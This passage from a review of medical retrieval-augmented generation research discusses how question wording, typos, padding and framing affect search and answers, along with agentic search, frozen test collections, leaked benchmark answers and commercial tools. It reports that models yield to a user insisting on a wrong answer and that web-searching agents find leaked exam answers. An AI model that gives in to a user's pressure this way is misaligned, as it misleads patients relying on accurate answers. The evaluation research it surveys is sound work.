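| Original | 45.2 | 36.1 |
| More formal | 37.9 | 34.8 |
| More ambiguous | 33.4 | 30.2 |
| Padded | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 35.9 | 30.4 |
| Typing errors in 25% of words | 29.9 | 27.8 |

BM25 did better than BGE on the original questions but worse on the padded ones, probably because the irrelevant words brought in irrelevant articles. Patients often include irrelevant details in their questions. A patient asking about amantadine might first describe her diagnosis, her job and her sister's advice, which gives BM25 dozens of extra words to match.

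The experimenters then tested three generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own, once without documents and once with only the correct ones. Typing errors hurt performance a lot when the models had no documents, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct documents, at least when only 10% of the words had errors. Padding and ambiguity lowered the BioASQ scores even with the correct documents. A fixed-document test would therefore detect much of the harm from rambling questions but little of the harm from misspelled ones.

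The end-to-end results weakly support the same conclusion. For BGE with Llama 3.1 8B, the experimenters correlated changes in the final score with changes in the search results and with changes in the generator's score on correct documents. With typing errors in 10% of the words, the correlations were 0.21 for the search and 0.04 for the generator. With padding, they were 0.05 and 0.35. All of these are weak, so much of the variation has some other cause. The experimenters also cut each retrieved document to 100 words. A PubMed abstract is often twice that long and puts its conclusion last, so the generator may not have seen the answer even when the search had found it.

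Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, compared systems with and without retrieval on general-knowledge questions. On one dataset, PopQA, changes of style and grammar lowered the scores of nine open models by an average of 10.8% without retrieval and 22.5% with it, in relative terms. A hypothetical model that scored 30% alone and 60% with retrieval would therefore fall to 26.8% and 46.5%, so it would still do better with retrieval. Translating a question into Afrikaans and back reduced the retrievers' success by about 20%, typing errors by 19%, and extra politeness by only 6%.

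Some medical systems handle rewording well. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns a doctor's question into a database query over a table of trial results. Brand names, disease abbreviations and lower-case text changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but a typing error in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. The same error would probably do more harm to a BM25 search. If a patient types "amantadne", the misspelled word matches almost nothing, and the search returns abstracts about fatigue in multiple sclerosis that may concern any drug.

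### When a fixed-document result is too small or too large

Rewording a question can affect the answer directly and by changing which documents the system retrieves, but a fixed-document test measures only the direct effect. If both effects make the answer worse, as is clearest with misspelled drug names, the test understates how much worse a patient's answer would be.

It is harder to say whether Yun and colleagues' framing result overstates or understates the effect in systems that search for themselves. "Does amantadine work for fatigue?" and "Does amantadine not work for fatigue?" differ by one word, and BM25 gives "not" very little weight because so many abstracts contain it. Vector search seems no better at noticing it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to TREC BioGen 2025, where one task was to find abstracts that contradict a given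 statement. On a smaller set of labelled scientific claims, the team's vector-based methods scored as low as 0.023, on a scale where 1 means that a contradicting abstract always comes first. A pipeline that began with BM25 and then looked for phrases such as "no evidence of" scored 0.750. A retriever that can't distinguish a finding from its denial will probably return much the same passages to a hopeful patient and a sceptical one, so holding the documents fixed changes little for questions like these.

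Other templates differ in words that do affect the search. "Are there scientific studies showing amantadine is harmful?" would match abstracts about side effects, while the version with "good" would match different ones. Each patient would then get evidence that fits the wording of their question, so framing could reduce agreement in real use by more than the 4.2 points measured.

The effect could also be smaller when a system searches for itself. Yun and colleagues gave the models the separate trials from each Cochrane review. These trials often leave room for interpretation, but a real search may find the review itself. In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, the user's leaning made almost no difference to GPT-5 once it had a helpful page. A system that finds a clear review may therefore be steadier than the fixed-document test suggests, and one that finds nothing useful may be less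 steady. Finding nothing useful is common, since only 21.8% of the top 16 passages in the test by Kim and colleagues were relevant.

### Systems that decide whether to search

Some systems don't search for every question. Li and Zhu trained a classifier to decide when to search, and other developers leave that decision to the language model that writes the answer. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested systems where the language model decides, using general-knowledge questions. Twelve people rewrote 600 questions, twice each, without changing the meaning. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the rewrites changed the decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases.

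When a system searches for itself, one patient could get an answer based on trials, while another who asked the same question in different words could get one based on the model's learned knowledge. A fixed-document test can't detect this because the model always receives the documents.

The 55% overstates the harm, because a changed decision matters only if the model needed the search. Jang and colleagues found that needed searches were missing in at most 9.4% of cases, with spelling errors the worst cause. Some changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. Asking the identical question twice would measure that variation. But accuracy did fall. On questions that combine facts from several documents, one system scored 59.2% with the original wording, 45.8% with spelling errors and 43.4% with the human rewrites. The larger model was generally more accurate than the smaller one but no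 more stable.

### Repeated searches

Many newer systems are agents, which write their own search queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. The patient's wording influences the first query, and each search's results influence the next query, so small differences can grow from step to step.

In an example from Jang and colleagues, a model had to compare the directors of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. The model's first two search queries were almost identical whether it was given the original question or a human rewrite. By the fourth search, the model given the rewrite was looking for a Korean film, although *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is Ethiopian, and it missed the evidence. A medical agent could similarly switch from searching for amantadine to searching for modafinil if its first results mentioned both.

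An agent can also fail after a successful search. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) separated these failures by controlling one stage at a time. It used general questions that need several documents, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model first answered without documents. The experimenters then put its wrong answers back into the conversation, as earlier replies from the model or as claims by the user.

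In the part without a search, the models received passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron, an open model, was 16.1 points less accurate when its earlier wrong answer appeared in the conversation as a confident statement, and 32.9 points less accurate when the user insisted on that answer. Another open model, gpt-oss, lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, more often because it declined to answer than because it repeated the error. In medicine, declining would be safer than repeating the error. A similar situation arises when a patient returns to a chatbot to question its earlier advice, but most fixed-document tests start with an empty conversation.

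In the other part, two agents did their own searching. The experimenters placed the page with the answer first in the search results, but the agents often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage into the prompt worked much better. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs. This part used only 25 or 26 questions per agent, so the effect sizes are rough. But the agents did fail to open pages and to stop searching, and a test with supplied documents can't show either failure.

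Finding more of the right documents may not help an agent that searches for itself. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

A score with supplied documents is an upper limit for the whole system only if those documents are the best available. An agent that searches for itself could answer the amantadine question better than a model tested on only the five trials in the 2007 Cochrane review, because it could find the 2021 placebo-controlled trial.

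### Frozen collections and recorded searches

An agent chooses its documents as it searches, so an experimenter can't fix them in advance but can fix the collection they come from. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built frozen collections of scientific papers and ran the same agent, DR Tulu, with different search tools. Each of the 150 short healthcare questions describes one paper among 50,000, and the agent has to identify it.

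| Search tool (ten results per search) | Correct paper identified (%) |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 88.8 |
| gte-Qwen, a vector retriever | 69.7 |
| ReasonIR, a vector retriever trained for questions that need reasoning | 57.0 |

The agent, the questions and the collection were the same in each row, so the 32-point range comes from the search tool. Hu and colleagues explain that the agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suit BM25 but are a poor match for a retriever trained on full questions. The earlier finding that BM25 performs badly on padded questions may matter less for agents, which strip out the padding before they search.

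With a live web search, the same agent identified 58.0% of the papers. The comparison with the frozen collection puts web search at a disadvantage, because the collection was certain to contain the right paper and had far fewer wrong ones. The test also measures only whether the agent finds a paper, which is one part of answering a patient's question.

Recording searches is an easier way to get some control. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of scientific answers, scores them using web searches that exclude anything published after April 15, 2026. A program saves the results of each search and returns them when a later run uses the same query and settings. If an agent changes even one word of its query, the program searches the live web instead. Recorded results can therefore reproduce a past run when the queries repeat, but a test that compares two wordings of a question needs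 a frozen collection, which can respond to any query.

Frozen collections also keep test answers out of reach. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that answered medical exam questions with access to the whole web, where many exam questions are posted, often with their answers. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions in the test. It scored 72.5% without web access and 87.3% with it.

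The leaked answers explain some of the 15-point gain, but probably less than half. Based on the subgroup results of Wang and colleagues, the agent scored about 95% on the questions whose answers it found and about 85% on the rest. The effect can be smaller still for a stronger system. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could not have raised its score by much.

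Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA its leakage rate was 78%, because the questions come from PubMed articles. Calling this a leak is reasonable in a test of reasoning, but a search done for a patient is meant to find the article that answers the question.

### What outsiders can learn about commercial tools

Doctors already use commercial systems that search the medical literature and write a cited answer. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, Undermind, Consensus, SciSpace, Elicit, MediSearch, EvidenceHunt and Scite. ChatGPT wrote 12 questions about treatments, causes and prognosis, then listed the medical concepts in the tools' answers to each question. The team sorted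 these concepts into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". Information scientists advised at each step.

The eight tools did not differ significantly in how many must-have concepts they covered (p = 0.95), and none covered every concept consistently. With 12 questions, only a large difference would have been significant, so the result doesn't establish that the tools are equally good. The list of concepts also came from the tools' own answers, so if all eight had failed to mention that people with kidney disease need less amantadine, the list would have left it out and no tool would have scored lower for omitting it. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a tool can mention the right concept and get it wrong.

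The comparison can't show why one tool missed a concept that another included. Each tool's company chooses the collection, retriever, number of passages, prompt and model, and can change any of them without telling users. An outsider usually can't give the generator the same abstracts for two wordings of a question. Wang and colleagues note that the commercial research agents they tested return a summary and a list of web addresses, without the queries or intermediate evidence. Nobody can rebuild the prompt from a reference list, because the list leaves out passages that the model read but didn't cite.

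An outsider can still measure the total effect of wording. They could ask each version of the amantadine question ten times on the same day, in mixed order, and record the conclusion and references each time. If conclusions differ more often between wordings than within the same wording, the wording affects that product's answers. If the references also change more between wordings, the search is probably part of the reason. This test would not show whether the new references caused the new conclusion, because the generator also received a differently worded question.

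### A supported answer can still mislead

Yun and colleagues summarise three studies that show how an answer with sources can fail a patient. Wu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) checked whether the sources that models cite support their answers. A GPT-4 system with retrieval gave fully supported answers to only 30% of the general public's questions, and did better on experts' questions. The people least able to check a source were therefore more likely to get an answer that its sources didn't fully support. Fixed-document tests can measure the same failure, but only if the experimenters score the citations as well as the conclusion.

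Wong and colleagues (2025) described how commercial RAG systems can take accurate facts out of context or reinforce a patient's misconception. For example, an answer could correctly report that fatigue scores fell on amantadine in the 2021 trial but omit that they fell about as much on placebo. Checking each statement against its source would miss this omission, but checking the answer against a list of required statements would catch it if the list included the placebo comparison. Yun and colleagues call Wong and colleagues' analysis of question framing preliminary, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

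The evidence may also be accurate and complete but not apply to the patient asking. Most amantadine trials lasted only a few weeks, while a patient may want to know about taking the drug for years. Someone with failing kidneys or several other prescriptions may be unlike anyone in the trials. A retriever can use these details only if the patient mentions them.

Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that models that do well on medical benchmarks perform worse when the general public uses them. Yun and colleagues think the likely reason is that people ask vague or incomplete questions. A fixed-document test gives the model a complete question and the evidence, and it ends when the model answers. A person at home may not mention their kidney disease, may ask a follow-up that changes the subject, or may stop reading after the first encouraging sentence, and better documents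 would not help with any of these problems.

US law relies partly on health professionals to catch errors in decision support software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software.

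Links to abstracts help with such a review, since a doctor can open the 2021 trial and see the placebo result within a minute. But a doctor who reads four favourable abstracts can't tell from them that the search missed a sceptical Cochrane review. The condition also concerns professionals, who are trained to do the checking. A patient may not be able to use the same links.

### Where retrieval supplies what the model lacks

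The strongest models gained little or nothing from retrieval on exam questions, probably because they had already learned the answers, but rare cases are different. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written from published case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient and what they did. Each question gives the patient's history up to the point where the standard options had run out, and asks for the next step. The reports date from after 2022 and have few citations. Lee and colleagues changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that a model could not just match the question to a report. Eight physicians rated the questions, and the benchmark consists of the 639 they found realistic.

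GPT-5.2 answered 56% of questions correctly without documents and up to 82% when it received reports retrieved from a collection of 53,617. This gain for a strong model is much larger than any in the exam-style tests. The collection included the report behind each question, as in MIRAGE, so the gain partly measures how well the retriever finds that report. The test resembles some real searches, since physicians interviewed by Lee and colleagues look for a similar earlier case when guidelines don't help. However, it overestimates the benefit for a patient whose case nobody has published.

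Most of the 15 retrievers ranked the right report first for fewer than half of the questions. Models also made many errors when they received the right report directly. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, more than 40% of these errors came from answering a different question, for instance by adding treatments when the question asked for a single step. The scoring required the model's main recommendation to match the report's, so a doctor might have accepted some of those answers.

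GPT-5.2 also helped to write the questions and judged the answers, which may have favoured it, though physicians agreed with its judgments in 93 of 100 sampled cases. A bigger limitation is that the "correct" step is what one medical team did for one patient. That step may have worked by luck, and no trial has tested it.

Repeated searching did not improve results here. A research agent based on o4-mini that searched the same collection scored 53.5%, slightly below GPT-5.2 with no documents. The two are different models, so this is weak evidence against agents in general, but it shows that more searching doesn't necessarily beat one good search.

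Retrieval should help most with information that no model can have learned, such as a drug approved last month or a hospital's own antibiotic policy. Vollmer and colleagues tested a case close to this, a German cancer guideline, and found that retrieval made invented or contradicted claims much rarer. For such questions, a fixed-document test is a good guide to how well the generator performs, since there is usually one known correct document. A system that searches for itself must also find the current version and leave out the one it replaced.

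A patient's own record is the most local source. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) give privacy rules as a reason for inventing the 1,268 patients in *Synthetic Hospital*. Physicians could hardly tell the patients' records from real ones. Every model works from the same charts, so these are fixed documents too, and the benchmark's designers know every diagnosis because they chose it. The best of ten models listed the patients' diagnoses about as well as the average of seven physicians, but clearly worse than the best physician. When summarising charts, even the best model missed roughly half of the important findings.
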